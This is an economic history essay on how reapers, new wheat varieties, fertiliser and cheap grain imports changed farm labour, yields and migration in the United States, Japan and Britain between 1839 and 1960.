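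The weak point of the threshold argument is its assumption that each farmer bought a machine only for his own fields. Two neighbours with ten acres of wheat each would together pass a 19-acre threshold. A farmer with fifty acres could also cut a neighbour's crop for a fee, leaving both better off. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, collected extensive data on buyers of early reapers and found a surprising number of small farmers among them. They also found local markets and cooperative arrangements for reaping.

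This considerably weakens farm size as an explanation for the delay. It weakens the other half of David's argument much less, since neighbours sharing a reaper would still compare its cost with the wages it saved. The model also treats the quality of the machine as fixed, but McCormick patented improvements in 1845 and 1847, opened a factory in Chicago in 1847, and by 1851 was selling about 1,000 reapers a year. Some farmers may have been waiting for a reaper that worked well.

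### Machines, new land and new wheat

Machines were not the only thing that changed between 1839 and 1909. Wheat growing also moved west, and yields rose a little. Parker and Klein tried to separate the three. For each region they calculated:

hours per bushel = (hours per acre before harvest + harvest hours per acre) ÷ yield + threshing hours per bushel

With the national averages for 1839, this is (13.6 + 13.9) ÷ 11.3 + 0.73, or about 3.17 hours. For 1907–11, it is (5.5 + 2.4) ÷ 14.0 + 0.20, or 0.76 hours. They then put the later values into the 1839 calculation, one or two at a time, to see how much each substitution would have raised output per hour on its own.

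| What changes (output per hour, 1839 = 100) | Wheat | Oats | Corn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per acre and in threshing (mainly machines) | 246 | 186 | 227 |
| Share of the crop grown in each region | 109 | 123 | 130 |
| Yields within each region | 118 | 106 | 119 |
| Machines and regions together | 377 | 372 | 330 |
| All three | 417 | 363 | 365 |

Parker and Klein attribute about 60 per cent of the gain in output per hour in wheat directly to mechanisation, and just over half of the gain in oats and corn. Mechanising reaping and threshing contributed far more than mechanising ploughing. The share due to the move west is harder to determine. By itself, the move would have raised output per hour in wheat by only 9 per cent, but once the later machines were in use it added another 54 per cent, because those machines saved the most labour on western land.

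Yields seem to have contributed very little, but Olmstead and Rhode (2002) argue in *The Red Queen and the Hard Reds* that they stayed level only because farmers and breeders constantly worked to stop them from falling. The title refers to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is. Olmstead and Rhode think economists were badly wrong to take the small contribution of yields, as they did for decades, to mean that plant breeding and pest control hardly mattered before the 1930s.

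Much of the West could not grow the wheat that farmers had in 1839. Eastern varieties died in the Plains winters or shrivelled in the summers. In 1858 John Klippart of the Ohio State Board of Agriculture, who knew the reaper and the thresher well, published a 700-page book on wheat in which he predicted that the commercial wheat belt would never extend beyond Ohio, Pennsylvania and western New York. He did not foresee that new varieties would extend it further. Red Fife, a hard spring wheat that an Ontario farmer multiplied from a single plant in 1842, opened up the northern prairies to wheat. Turkey, a hard winter wheat that Mennonite immigrants are usually said to have brought from southern Russia in 1873, did the same for Kansas and Nebraska. By 1919 about 80 per cent of American wheat land was planted with varieties that had not existed in North America before 1873.

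Pests were getting worse at the same time. The maggots of the Hessian fly sucked the sap from young plants, and farmers learned to avoid them by sowing winter wheat later. The grain midge, which arrived in the 1820s, made an earlier harvest necessary. Together, the two pests left New York farmers only the first three weeks of September for sowing. Stem rust, a fungus, could ruin a healthy crop in a couple of weeks, and breeders had to keep replacing varieties that had lost their resistance.

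Olmstead and Rhode estimated what would have happened in 1909 if farmers had still been growing the wheat varieties of 1839 and had done nothing about the new pests. They gave the older regions their 1839 yields and cut yields in the newer ones by a third. They then took off 10 to 20 per cent for insects and weeds, and up to 21 per cent for disease in the newer western areas. On these assumptions, the national yield falls from 14 bushels an acre to 7.5, and output per hour of labour falls from 1.32 bushels to 0.80. Output per hour was 0.32 bushels in 1839, so they credit biological innovation with about half of the gain between 1839 and 1909.

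Biology's share of the growth depends partly on how it is calculated. Olmstead and Rhode subtract one figure from another, but the gains multiply. Without the biological changes, output per hour would have risen about 2.5-fold, and those changes then raised it another 1.6-fold. In proportional terms, biology accounts for about a third of the growth. Olmstead and Rhode also assume that farmers would have kept planting every acre, although more than a quarter of the wheat land would have yielded too little to be worth sowing. On the other hand, they deliberately assume low losses to pests. Three agronomists they consulted thought that a farmer who took no precautions against the Hessian fly would have had no crop worth harvesting.

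The way the two kinds of change worked together matters more than the exact fraction. Labour-saving machines let a family handle more land, and new seed made much of that land usable. William Parker would probably have agreed, since *Two Hidden Sources of Productivity Growth in American Agriculture, 1860-1930* (DeCanio and Parker, 1982) put the fitting of plants and animals to local conditions at the centre of farm productivity. Olmstead and Rhode's *Creating Abundance* describes changes in corn, cotton, tobacco, fruit and livestock as large as those in wheat.

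### Scarce labour and the Civil War

Scarce labour may explain why Americans mechanised. The threshold calculation supports this, since higher wages make a machine worth buying on a smaller farm. So does the comparison with England, where southern farmers had cheap labour and held back from adopting threshing machines for decades.

But the causation could also run the other way. A settler with a reaper could farm more land, which made owning a farm more attractive and left fewer people willing to work for somebody else. Machines may therefore have helped create the shortage of hired hands that made more machines worth buying. Parker and Klein ask whether inventors would have produced these machines without expensive labour and empty land, and whether settlers would have moved west in such numbers without the machines. They leave both questions open, and could not have answered them from their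 figures.

The Civil War of 1861–65 took a great many men off northern farms within a few years, but its effect on mechanisation is hard to isolate. Weiss finds signs of important changes in farm productivity during the 1860s, and History News Network treats the decade as the one in which mechanisation took hold. Reaper sales, however, had already begun to rise rapidly in the mid-1850s, so the war can at most have sped up a change already under way. Figures for a whole decade also don't separate the effects of army recruitment from those of the railways, which had grown from 9,000 miles to 30,600 in the 1850s.

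Corn is a useful check on the argument that expensive labour led farmers to mechanise. Midwestern farmers grew corn and wheat in the same districts and hired from the same pool of workers, yet they kept picking corn by hand long after they had stopped cutting wheat by hand. High wages gave them a reason to want machines for both crops, but engineers had managed to build one only for wheat.

Estimates of labour hours per bushel do not show how many of the men who cut grain with cradle scythes lost harvest work to the reaper and how many had already left for other work.

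### A falling share of a growing number

The share of American workers in farming more than halved between 1840 and 1910, but the number of farm workers tripled.

Wheat shows how this could happen. Output rose about 7.5-fold between 1839 and 1909, from roughly 85 million bushels to 640 million, while output per hour rose about fourfold on Parker and Klein's figures. The total labour needed therefore went up:

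1839: 85 million bushels × 3.17 hours ≈ 270 million hours

1909: 640 million bushels × 0.76 hours ≈ 490 million hours

Wheat growing took about 80 per cent more labour in total in 1909 than in 1839, despite the reaper, the binder and the steam thresher. By the same calculation, labour on corn rose by a similar proportion. If Americans had wanted no more wheat in 1909 than before, the crop would have taken only about 65 million hours of labour, three-quarters less than in 1839.

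Demand grew mainly because there were more people to feed, not because each person ate much more bread. The American workforce grew about 6.5-fold between 1840 and 1910, nearly as fast as the wheat crop, so most of the extra grain went to the larger population. Exports, chiefly to Europe, took much of the rest. Railways carried the grain to these buyers, and land was available to grow it. Western wheat acreage rose from about 2 million to 40 million, while the Northeast's shrank only slightly. Young people who could not find a place on an eastern farm could start one further west or work in the towns, where employment was growing even faster.

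This depended on having more land to settle. Parker and Klein judged that the westward movement was almost complete by 1907–11. US wheat acreage fell from about 49 million acres in 1899 to about 46 million in 1909, and corn acreage was barely growing. The number of farm workers peaked at about the same time.

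## Fertiliser from guano to synthetic nitrogen, 1840–1960

By 1910 American farmers had little new land left to plough, so larger harvests had to come increasingly from higher yields. European and Japanese farmers had run short of land much earlier, and many already bought fertiliser. Unlike the reaper or the threshing machine, fertiliser reduces the land needed for a given harvest.

### What crops take from the soil

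Every harvest removes nutrients from the field, and crops need three of them in large amounts. Plants use nitrogen to build proteins and chlorophyll, the green pigment that captures sunlight. They use phosphorus to build genetic material and move energy around their cells, and potassium to control the water in their tissues. A shortage of any one limits the yield, so extra nitrogen does little for a field that lacks phosphorus.

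Nitrogen is often the nutrient that limits crop growth, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?*, even though it makes up 78 per cent of the air. Plants cannot break the triple bond between the two atoms of a nitrogen molecule, but bacteria on the roots of clover, beans and other legumes can, and they turn the gas into compounds that plants can absorb.

Before 1840 farmers relied on legumes and manure. Manure mostly returned to the soil what animals had already eaten from it, and farmers had to cart it to the field. Clover added new nitrogen but no new phosphorus or potassium, and a field under clover grew no wheat that year. Even so, Melillo (2012), in *The First Green Revolution*, credits legumes with part of the large rise in European farm productivity between 1750 and 1880. In 1840 the German chemist Justus von Liebig argued that farmers had to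 put back everything a crop removed, and he predicted that factories would one day make the replacements.

### Guano, bones, nitrate and potash

Guano, or dried bird droppings, was the first fertiliser shipped across oceans in bulk. Seabirds had left deep deposits of it on the Chincha Islands off Peru, where hardly any rain fell to wash out the nitrogen. Cushman (2005), in *The Most Valuable Birds in the World*, estimates that Peru exported 12.7 million tons between 1840 and 1880 for about £150 million, or roughly £12 a ton. In the United States, by Melillo's account, the price reached $76 a ton in 1850 and later settled at about $50. Farmers complained so much that President Millard Fillmore promised to address the problem in his annual message of 1850. In 1856 Congress allowed citizens to claim unoccupied guano islands for the United States.

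At $50 a ton, guano was too expensive to use heavily on American wheat. It contained about 15 per cent nitrogen, so a generous dressing of 58 kilograms of nitrogen per acre took nearly 0.4 of a ton and cost about $20. An ordinary wheat crop of 14 bushels an acre, at a dollar a bushel, was worth only $14. Southern planters used guano on tobacco and cotton instead.

Chinese labourers bound by debt did much of the digging. At least 100,000 Chinese workers went to Peru between 1847 and 1874, most of them to plantations, and about one in ten died on the voyage. Melillo thinks that as many as 10,000 dug guano. Each had a quota of four tons a day and earned about seven pesos a month, then worth about seven dollars. Mathew (1977), in *A Primitive Export Sector*, treats a six-day week as normal, so a worker who met the quota would have earned about seven cents per ton. One visitor wrote that overseers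 flogged workers almost constantly, and guards kept them from escaping on foreign ships. In late 1875, 98 of the 355 Chinese workers on one island were in hospital. Little of the money from guano sales went to the workers. Mathew cites an estimate that the Peruvian government took 65 per cent of gross sales from its main British contract between 1849 and 1861, and that freight took most of the rest.

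Phosphorus came from bones and later from phosphate rock. Both contain calcium phosphate, which barely dissolves in water, so plants absorb it very slowly. In 1842 John Bennet Lawes, an English landowner, patented a way of treating calcium phosphate with sulphuric acid to make superphosphate, which dissolves easily. Potassium came mainly from German potash salts, which miners near Stassfurt began digging for fertiliser in the 1860s. Germany supplied almost the whole world market until the First World War cut off its exports.

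As the guano ran out in the 1870s, buyers turned to sodium nitrate from the Atacama Desert. Chile seized the richest deposits from Peru and Bolivia in the war of 1879–83. Workers in the desert blasted out the rock, crushed it, dissolved the nitrate in hot water and bagged the crystals. Recruiters had lent them the fare north, and the companies paid them in tokens that only company shops accepted. In December 1907 about 20,000 strikers gathered in the port of Iquique to demand higher wages. Troops opened fire on a crowd at a school and killed several thousand people, by Melillo's account.

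Chile exported 2.75 million tonnes of nitrate in 1913, and Germany was one of the largest buyers. Germany's imports had grown from 55,000 tonnes in 1880 to 747,000, while its wheat yields rose from 19 to 35 bushels an acre. Nitrate accounted for only part of that rise, because most of Europe's nitrate went to sugar beet, and German farmers were also adding potash and phosphate and sowing better seed.

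### Wheat with and without fertiliser

Lawes also started the longest record of fertiliser's effect on a crop when he sowed wheat in autumn 1843 in Broadbalk, a field on his estate at Rothamsted, north of London. Rothamsted Research's *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment* (2024) describes how scientists still grow wheat there and compare plots that receive farmyard manure with plots that receive different mixtures of fertiliser. One plot has had neither since the beginning. The figures below come from Rothamsted Research's guides to the experiment (1984, 1991, 2006). One tonne per hectare is about 15 bushels an acre.

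| Wheat | Tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|
| Similar land nearby, farmed in rotation, 1840s | 1.5 |
| No manure or fertiliser, wheat every year | 1.0–1.6 |
| No manure or fertiliser, in rotation, 1980s and 1990s | 2.6–2.8 |
| Manure or full fertiliser, before 1968 | about 2.5 |
| Manure or full fertiliser, after the new variety of 1968 | about 5 |
| Manure or full fertiliser, early 1980s | 7–8 |

Plots with a full mixture of fertilisers, including 144 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, yielded about as much as plots with manure, and both yielded roughly two and a half times as much as the plot with neither. Farmers could therefore buy fertiliser to get yields that had previously required manure from a herd of cattle. The comparison with the untreated plot overstates the benefit, because hardly any farmer grew wheat every year on unmanured land. The fertilised plots yielded about two-thirds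 more than the 1.5 tonnes that neighbouring farms got by rotating their crops.

Yields on the fertilised plots then showed no lasting improvement for more than a century. They doubled only after 1968, when Rothamsted replaced a tall old wheat with a shorter-strawed variety. Tall wheat tends to fall over when heavy fertilising makes its ears large, which wastes some of the extra nitrogen. The new variety may not account for the whole increase, since *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK* lists weedkillers and other chemicals among the changes that began that year. Fertiliser did much more for a crop once breeders had produced plants that could use it.

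### Making ammonia from air

Guano and nitrate were finite deposits. In 1898 William Crookes, president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, warned that "all civilized nations" risked running short of food as their soils wore out. He recommended Chilean nitrate as the best natural source of nitrogen. A decade later the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to use the air instead. His patent, which he filed in October 1908 according to Erisman and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, covered this reaction:

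N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃ + heat

One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen combine to form two of ammonia. Plants can use the ammonia after soil bacteria have converted it, or a factory can turn it into solid fertiliser. The reaction also runs backwards, with ammonia breaking up into the two gases, and the difficulty was to produce a useful amount of ammonia at a useful speed.

Raising the pressure shifts the balance towards ammonia, because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, which take up less room. At low temperatures, nitrogen's triple bond breaks too slowly for a factory to be profitable, but the reaction gives off heat, so heating the mixture shifts the balance back towards the original gases. An iron catalyst, a material that speeds up the reaction without being consumed, allows nitrogen molecules to split at a much lower temperature than they otherwise would. The gases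 still had to be heated to around 500°C and compressed to about 200 times atmospheric pressure. Only some of the gas turned to ammonia on each pass, so the plant cooled the mixture, drew off the liquid ammonia and sent the remaining gas through again.

Haber demonstrated the process in his laboratory in July 1909, according to IFDC, a fertiliser research organisation. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, then had to make it work on an industrial scale. Hot hydrogen under pressure seeps into steel and weakens it, so Bosch's team lined the reactors and, as American Scientist explains, used nitrogen to flush away the hydrogen that leaked through the lining. They also found a cheap iron catalyst. BASF's *Fertilizer out of thin air* dates the start of production at Oppau, near the company's main works, to September 1913.

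By 1914 BASF's Oppau plant was making 20 tons of usable nitrogen a day, or about 7,000 tons a year, at a time when Chile's nitrate exports contained around 440,000 tonnes of nitrogen. After the war began, the Royal Navy stopped Chilean nitrate from reaching Germany, and BASF switched the plant from fertiliser to explosives. It could do this because ammonia can be oxidised to nitric acid, which is used to make both.

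### A gain that came mostly after 1945

Synthetic nitrogen and the wider change in American farming came about a generation later than popular accounts often suggest when they place machines and fertiliser together in the early twentieth century. Vaclav Smil's history of ammonia synthesis, *Enriching the Earth*, describes its spread between 1918 and 1950 as slow. Most of the growth came after the Second World War, when plants that had made ammonia for munitions could turn to fertiliser.

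The figures in the table come from the long series that the economists Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan assembled for the United States and Japan in *Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development* (1971). The fertiliser figures are kilograms of the three main nutrients per hectare of arable land, and output per hectare is an index that starts at 100 in each country.

| Year | US fertiliser | US output per hectare | Japan fertiliser | Japan output per hectare |
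|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 1.5 | 100 | 13 | 100 |
| 1900 | 3.3 | 91 | 17 | 135 |
| 1920 | 5.0 | 72 | 63 | 184 |
| 1940 | 9.5 | 94 | 115 | 205 |
| 1960 | 41.6 | 143 | 260 | 280 |

Four-fifths of the increase in American fertiliser use came after 1940, as did the entire net gain in output per hectare. Output per hectare was lower in 1940 than in 1880, probably in part because farming had spread onto drier land. Most of the fall in the share of American workers in farming had happened by 1940, so fertiliser cannot explain much of it.

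By 1920, Japanese farmers were using more fertiliser per hectare than American farmers would use in 1960, and their output per hectare had risen by 84 per cent. Farmers in much of northern Europe had also raised their yields before 1914, using nitrate, potash and superphosphate. Synthetic nitrogen from the Haber-Bosch process contributed little to either gain.

Factories worldwide made over 2 billion tonnes of reactive nitrogen between 1950 and 2000, according to GRID-Arendal's *Production of nitrogen fertilizer in relation to world population*, while the population rose from about 2.6 billion to over 6 billion. Smil, in *Detonator of the population explosion*, estimated around the end of the century that almost two-fifths of the people then alive would not have existed without ammonia synthesis. The estimate depends on assumptions about what farmers would have done without synthetic ammonia.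 It also concerns a world of six billion people and provides little evidence about farm jobs before 1940.

Cheap ammonia also eliminated jobs in Chile's nitrate region, thousands of miles from the fields that used the nitrate. The region's population had grown from under 180,000 in 1890 to 345,000 in 1925. Synthetic nitrogen then took most of the market, and many of the mining settlements became ghost towns.

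### Fewer hours per tonne, more hours per acre

Suppose an acre yields one tonne of grain for 20 hours of work. Fertiliser doubles the yield, but somebody has to spread it and there is more grain to cut and haul, so the acre now takes 24 hours:

24 hours ÷ 2 tonnes = 12 hours per tonne, down from 20

Labour per tonne has fallen by 40 per cent even though each acre employs a fifth more people. What happens to total employment depends on how much grain buyers want and how much land stays in use. For a district with 1,000 acres:

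| | Acres farmed | Tonnes sold | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fertiliser | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| After, sales double | 1,000 | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| After, sales rise by half | 750 | 1,500 | 18,000 |
| After, sales unchanged | 500 | 1,000 | 12,000 |

Sales have to grow by two-thirds for total hours worked to stay the same. If they grow by less, farmers stop cultivating the poorest land, and the people who worked it lose their jobs. Labourers on good land might notice only that they had more work, while people left the districts that could not compete.

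The assumption that hours per acre rise is reasonable but not certain. Hayami and Ruttan point out that bought fertiliser saved Japanese farmers the work of collecting and preparing their own, and that well-fertilised crops may need less weeding.

Japan comes close to a case of rising yields without much machinery. Figures in *Technical Change and Innovation in Agriculture* show that its farmland productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1880 and 1920, while farm labour fell by only 0.3 per cent a year. Labour dropped quickly only after 1955, when farmers were buying machines and the cities were booming. The Japanese record shows that yields can rise for forty years without a large fall in farm labour, but it doesn't show what would have happened to farm jobs without fertiliser.

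On Hayami and Ruttan's figures, the land farmed by each male worker in the United States more than doubled between 1940 and 1960. Output grew by 47 per cent and output per hectare by 52 per cent, so the total area of arable land shrank by only about 4 per cent. The fall in farm numbers therefore had much more to do with machines, or with people leaving for town, than with higher yields making fields unnecessary. Fertiliser still held down the demand for labour, because without the higher yields the same harvest would have needed about half as much land again, and people to work it.

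Economists have since tested directly whether higher yields move workers off farms, using data from many countries.

### Land-scarce Japan and labour-scarce America

Hayami and Ruttan wanted to explain why two countries with successful farm sectors had changed in such different ways. Splitting output per worker into yield and land per worker makes the contrast plain. Between 1880 and 1960:

United States: 1.43 × 4.6 ≈ 6.6-fold growth in output per male worker

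Japan: 2.8 × 1.6 ≈ 4.5-fold

Higher output per hectare accounted for about a fifth of the proportional growth in output per worker in the United States and about 70 per cent in Japan. Land per farm worker rose from 10 hectares in 1880 to 46 in 1960 in the United States, and from 0.6 to just under 1 in Japan. *Factor Prices and Technical Change in Agricultural Development* (Hayami and Ruttan, 1969) describes Japanese innovation as mainly biological and chemical and American innovation as mainly mechanical.

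Their explanation, called induced innovation, is that prices influence what people invent as well as which existing tools they buy. Where land is scarce and therefore expensive, farmers press suppliers and public research stations for ways to get more from each hectare. Where labour is scarce, they ask for machines.

Fertiliser was the best evidence for the theory. Zvi Griliches, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1958 that the fall in fertiliser prices relative to crop prices explained most of the growth in American fertiliser use, and that farmers took several years to adjust fully. Hayami and Ruttan compared fertiliser prices with land prices at five-year intervals from 1880 to 1960. Changes in that ratio alone accounted for almost 90 per cent of the variation in American fertiliser use per hectare, and the relationship in Japan looked very similar.

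They did not think cheap fertiliser was enough by itself. In the early 1960s, fertiliser was cheaper relative to rice for farmers in South-East Asia than it had been for Japanese farmers in 1900. Yields in South-East Asia stayed low because nobody had yet bred tropical rice that responded well to fertiliser. This is consistent with the results for wheat at Rothamsted, where heavy fertilising raised yields only to a limited extent until the variety changed.

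The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on 17 observations of quantities that mostly moved in one direction for decades. Two such series usually fit each other well whether or not one causes the other. Better crop varieties also raise the price of land, so innovation may have changed the price ratio as well as responded to it.

Some economists object to the theory itself. W. E. G. Salter argued that a competitive firm pays each input what the last unit of it adds to output, so no input is more expensive than another relative to what it adds, and the firm has no reason to save labour in particular. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey makes the same point in *An Open Letter to Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode*: "A dollar saved is a dollar saved".

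A small example illustrates Hayami and Ruttan's answer to Salter. Suppose the same research budget could produce either of two ways of growing a crop. One takes 4 days of labour and 10 acres, and the other takes 8 days and 5 acres. With labour at $2 a day and land at $1 an acre, the first costs $18 and the second $21, so the labour-saving method is the better investment. If the two prices are swapped, the costs become $24 and $18, and the land-saving method is better. A dollar saved on labour is worth the same as a dollar saved on land, but prices determine which invention saves more dollars. This seems right in theory, provided that researchers can roughly predict what each line of work will yield.

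Evidence from within the United States is a bigger problem for the theory of induced innovation. Olmstead and Rhode (1993), in *Induced Innovation in American Agriculture*, examined states and regions between 1880 and 1980 and found no support for it. Their later work on wheat is also evidence against it, since American farmers and breeders put enormous effort into new varieties when land was cheap and, under the theory, they should have cared mainly about machines. More recent tests have mostly gone against the theory too. *Nonneutral Marginal Innovation Costs, Omitted Variables, and Induced Innovation* describes an exception, a 2015 study by Cowan, Lee and Shumway. They looked at public research spending as well as the prices farmers paid, and found more support than the tests that used prices alone.

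Prices clearly influenced how much fertiliser farmers bought, but Hayami and Ruttan's view that prices also directed a century of invention is much less certain.

### Cotton under acreage limits

To hold up cotton prices, US federal programmes limited the area that each grower could plant in 1950 and again from 1953 to 1964. They did not limit output, so growers could still sell more by raising yields on the permitted land.

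Cotton yields rose by 81 per cent between 1949 and 1964, according to *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003). The paper cites an estimate by Raymond Christinsen and Ronald Aines that over half of the gain in the 1950s came from heavier use of stronger fertilisers, partly because growers were trying to make up for acres lost to planting limits. Some of the rest probably came from the limits themselves, since growers who had to give up land had good reason to give up their worst fields first, which would raise the average yield of the remaining land.

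Fertiliser saved labour in growing cotton but not in picking it. If ploughing and hoeing took the same time per acre as before, an 81 per cent higher yield cut that work by 45 per cent per bale. The time needed to pick cotton by hand rose roughly in proportion to the yield, so fertiliser increased the harvest work on a given field.

The acreage programmes more than offset this in some places. In 1958 growers took payments to withdraw 4.9 million acres from cotton, 29 per cent of the area planted two years earlier, and no longer needed workers to plough, hoe or pick cotton on that land. Growers in Alabama planted only 52 per cent of the cotton acreage they were allowed, while those in Arizona planted 96 per cent. When the payments stopped in 1959, planting recovered in the Mississippi Delta but never completely in the south-east, where more of the land was poor.

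## Cheaper food and the move to the cities, 1846–1914

Europeans could also get more food from abroad. Much of the wheat that American settlers cut with reapers and binders went to Britain, which had repealed the Corn Laws, its protective duties on imported grain, in 1846. By the 1890s British bread was much cheaper, and millions of people had left the countryside. *Migration, Urbanisation and Socio-Economic Change, England and Wales 1851-1911*, a project description from the British research funder UKRI, puts the urban share of the population at 50.4 per cent in 1851 and 78.9 per cent in 1911.

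### How far prices fell

Wheat prices fell sharply only about three decades after repeal. The official average price was a little over 50 shillings a quarter in the 1850s and 1860s, only slightly less than in the 1840s. It then fell from 56s 9d in 1877 to 22s 10d in 1894. General wholesale prices fell by about a third over the same period, so wheat became roughly 40 per cent cheaper relative to other goods. A four-pound loaf in London went from about 8d in the early 1870s to between 5d and 6d in the 1890s. Bread fell less than wheat because part of the price of a loaf covered milling, baking and delivery.

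Farmers deciding between ploughing and grazing cared about the price of wheat relative to meat, milk, wool and other livestock products. Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024), in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade*, calculate it for England from 1701 onwards:

| Period | Wheat price relative to livestock products (before 1792 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1792–1815 | 111 |
| 1815–46 | 91 |
| 1846–71 | 78 |
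| 1871–1901 | 58 |

British wheat imports grew from 1.4 million quarters in 1846 to 9.0 million in 1871, then rose another 77 per cent by 1901. Prussia and Russia had been the usual suppliers, but the New World's share of imports rose from 17 per cent in 1846 to 43 per cent in 1871 and 95 per cent in 1901.

### Duties, transport and new land

Trade policy explains little of the collapse after 1877, because Britain had no wheat duty left to cut. Protection had been easing since the 1820s. Repeal lowered the duty to a shilling a quarter by 1849, about 2 per cent of the price, and Parliament abolished the remainder in 1869. Repeal had its main effect a generation later, when American grain arrived in an open British market.

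Transport did much more. Atlantic freight rates fell by around 70 per cent between 1840 and 1914 as steamships improved, and after the Civil War American railways reached the grain lands of the interior. O'Rourke (1997), in *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913*, finds that falling transport costs dramatically narrowed the gap between British and American grain prices. In *Globalization and History*, O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson put wheat in Liverpool at 58 per cent above the Chicago price in 1870 and 16 per cent above it in 1913. These figures allow a rough division of the fall in price:

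British price = Chicago price × (1 + gap)

The British price in 1913 was 0.67 times that of 1870. The narrower gap between British and Chicago prices accounts for a factor of 0.73 (1.16 ÷ 1.58), and the lower price in Chicago accounts for the remaining 0.92. In proportional terms, about four-fifths of the fall came from the narrower gap. That share depends on the starting date, because prices were low in 1870. Measured from the average British price of 1871–75, the gap accounts for a little over half of the fall.

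In *Wheat, Globalization and Economic History*, Sharp considers the usual story about price gaps flawed. He argues that cheaper transport per mile let Americans farm further inland. Chicago was close to the edge of the wheat belt in 1850 but hundreds of miles behind it by 1890, so a price gap measured from Chicago leaves out much of the journey. On this account, new land and cheaper transport were largely one cause, because a prairie farm without a railway could not sell to Liverpool.

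The division by price also understates what American machines contributed. Exports on that scale would normally have raised the Chicago price. The wheat crop of 1909 would have taken about four times as much labour with the hand tools of 1839, and it is hard to see who would have done the extra work.

### Free trade and tariffs

France and Germany used tariffs to keep out some of the cheap grain. Germany introduced a duty of 10 marks a tonne in 1879 and had raised it to 50 marks by 1887. The French duty reached 70 francs a tonne in 1894, when British wheat sold for the equivalent of about 130 francs.

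O'Rourke finds that cheap grain lowered rents throughout Europe and that tariffs propped them up, by amounts that varied a good deal between countries. Cheap grain raised real wages in Britain but lowered them elsewhere. Everywhere it made food cheaper and reduced the demand for farm labour. In Britain few people worked in farming by 1870, so cheaper food mattered more than the fall in demand for farm labour. Where a large part of the workforce still farmed, people leaving the land competed for other jobs and held wages down across the economy.

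Just before the First World War, about two-fifths of French workers and a third of German workers were still in farming, compared with 11 per cent of men in England and Wales. Tariffs probably kept some French and German workers on the land, but tariffs cannot explain most of the difference, because both countries had a much larger share of their workers in farming than Britain did long before they had grain tariffs.

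The German tariffs did not protect every grain district either. Richard Bräuer and Felix Kersting studied Prussia between 1870 and 1913, and Leibniz IOS's *Trade Shocks, Labour Markets and Migration in the First Globalisation* (2025) summarises their results. American grain reduced the employment rate and total income, but income per head did not fall, and voters did not move to the political extremes. Bräuer and Kersting think this was because so many people moved away. Stable income per head is a good sign for the people who stayed, but it is a poorer measure of how the districts fared, because they shrank.

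### What cheaper bread was worth

In 1904 the Board of Trade, a British government department, collected weekly budgets from 1,944 working-class families in towns. The average family spent 22s 6d of its 36s 10d income on food, or 61 per cent. The share was 67 per cent for families with incomes below 25 shillings and 57 per cent for those with more than 40 shillings, as Engel's law predicts.

The average family bought 32 pounds of bread and flour a week for 3s 7d (43d). At the 8d a loaf of the early 1870s, the same weight of bread would have cost 64d:

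64d − 43d = 21d, or about 5 per cent of weekly income

The saving comes to about 8 per cent for the poorest group, because they ate nearly as much bread on a much smaller income. Families spent some of the money on other food. Tea and sugar consumption per head grew at least fourfold between the 1840s and 1900, helped by lower duties. Families could spend the rest of the saving on clothes, furniture, rail fares and other things that people in towns made or sold, or on higher urban rents.

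Heblich and colleagues reach a similar figure using a different method. They built a model of the economy of England and Wales in which each parish sells grain, livestock products and manufactures at world prices, and workers can move between parishes. They then lowered the price of grain and other crops by 19 per cent, the actual fall relative to livestock products between 1815–46 and 1871–1901, and held everything else constant. Workers in the model ended up 3.65 per cent better off. When Heblich and colleagues assumed that landowners could switch land between uses more easily, the gain was 4.1 per cent.

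Cheap grain was a small part of the rise in British living standards. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that real wages rose by 123 per cent between 1840 and 1900, while output per worker rose by 90 per cent.

### The wage lag before 1840

Workers had fared far worse in the preceding sixty years. On Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Allen argues that the new industries needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce, so most of the gains went to profits. Wages caught up once investors had built up enough capital for industry to employ more workers.

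In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein estimates that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark, using different prices, finds that real wages grew considerably faster.

Nicholas Crafts accepts that wages lagged, but in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022) he finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Workers spent most of their wages on food and housing, while much of the growth in output was in goods such as cotton cloth, whose prices were falling. A spinner's wage could keep its value in cloth and still buy hardly any more bread. If Crafts is right, expensive food explains much of what looks like a transfer from workers to employers, and the cheap grain that came later directly addressed the problem.

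I find no good reason to blame farm machinery for the lag.

The share of working men in England and Wales who were in farming hardly changed between 1761 and 1820, so for most of the period people were not moving from the land to the towns in large numbers.

### Wheat parishes and grazing parishes

The national figures don't show the large local differences. Eastern England, which is drier and flatter, suits wheat, while the west suits grass. Heblich and colleagues used this contrast to measure the local damage from imports. They scored more than 10,000 parishes by how well their soil and climate suit wheat, and compared the better half with the worse half at each census from 1801 to 1901. They allowed for distance from coalfields, market towns, London and Manchester, among other things.

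The two groups grew at similar rates until 1841. By 1901 the population of the wheat parishes had fallen about 18 per cent relative to the others, and the rental value of their land and buildings about 24 per cent. The population figure may be slightly too high, because it appears to come from a logarithmic coefficient of about −0.165, which converts to 15 per cent. These are relative changes, so a wheat parish's population did not necessarily shrink.

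More people in the wheat districts went on poor relief after repeal, although the difference had narrowed somewhat by the last two decades of the century, perhaps because so many had left. Labourers suffered more than farmers. Labourers' share of employment fell by more than 20 percentage points between 1851 and 1901 in the eastern places best suited to wheat, and by less than 10 points in the western places least suited to it. Between 1871 and 1901, farmers in England and Wales cut their cereal acreage by 29 per cent and expanded permanent pasture, which needs no ploughing, sowing or threshing, by 35 per cent.

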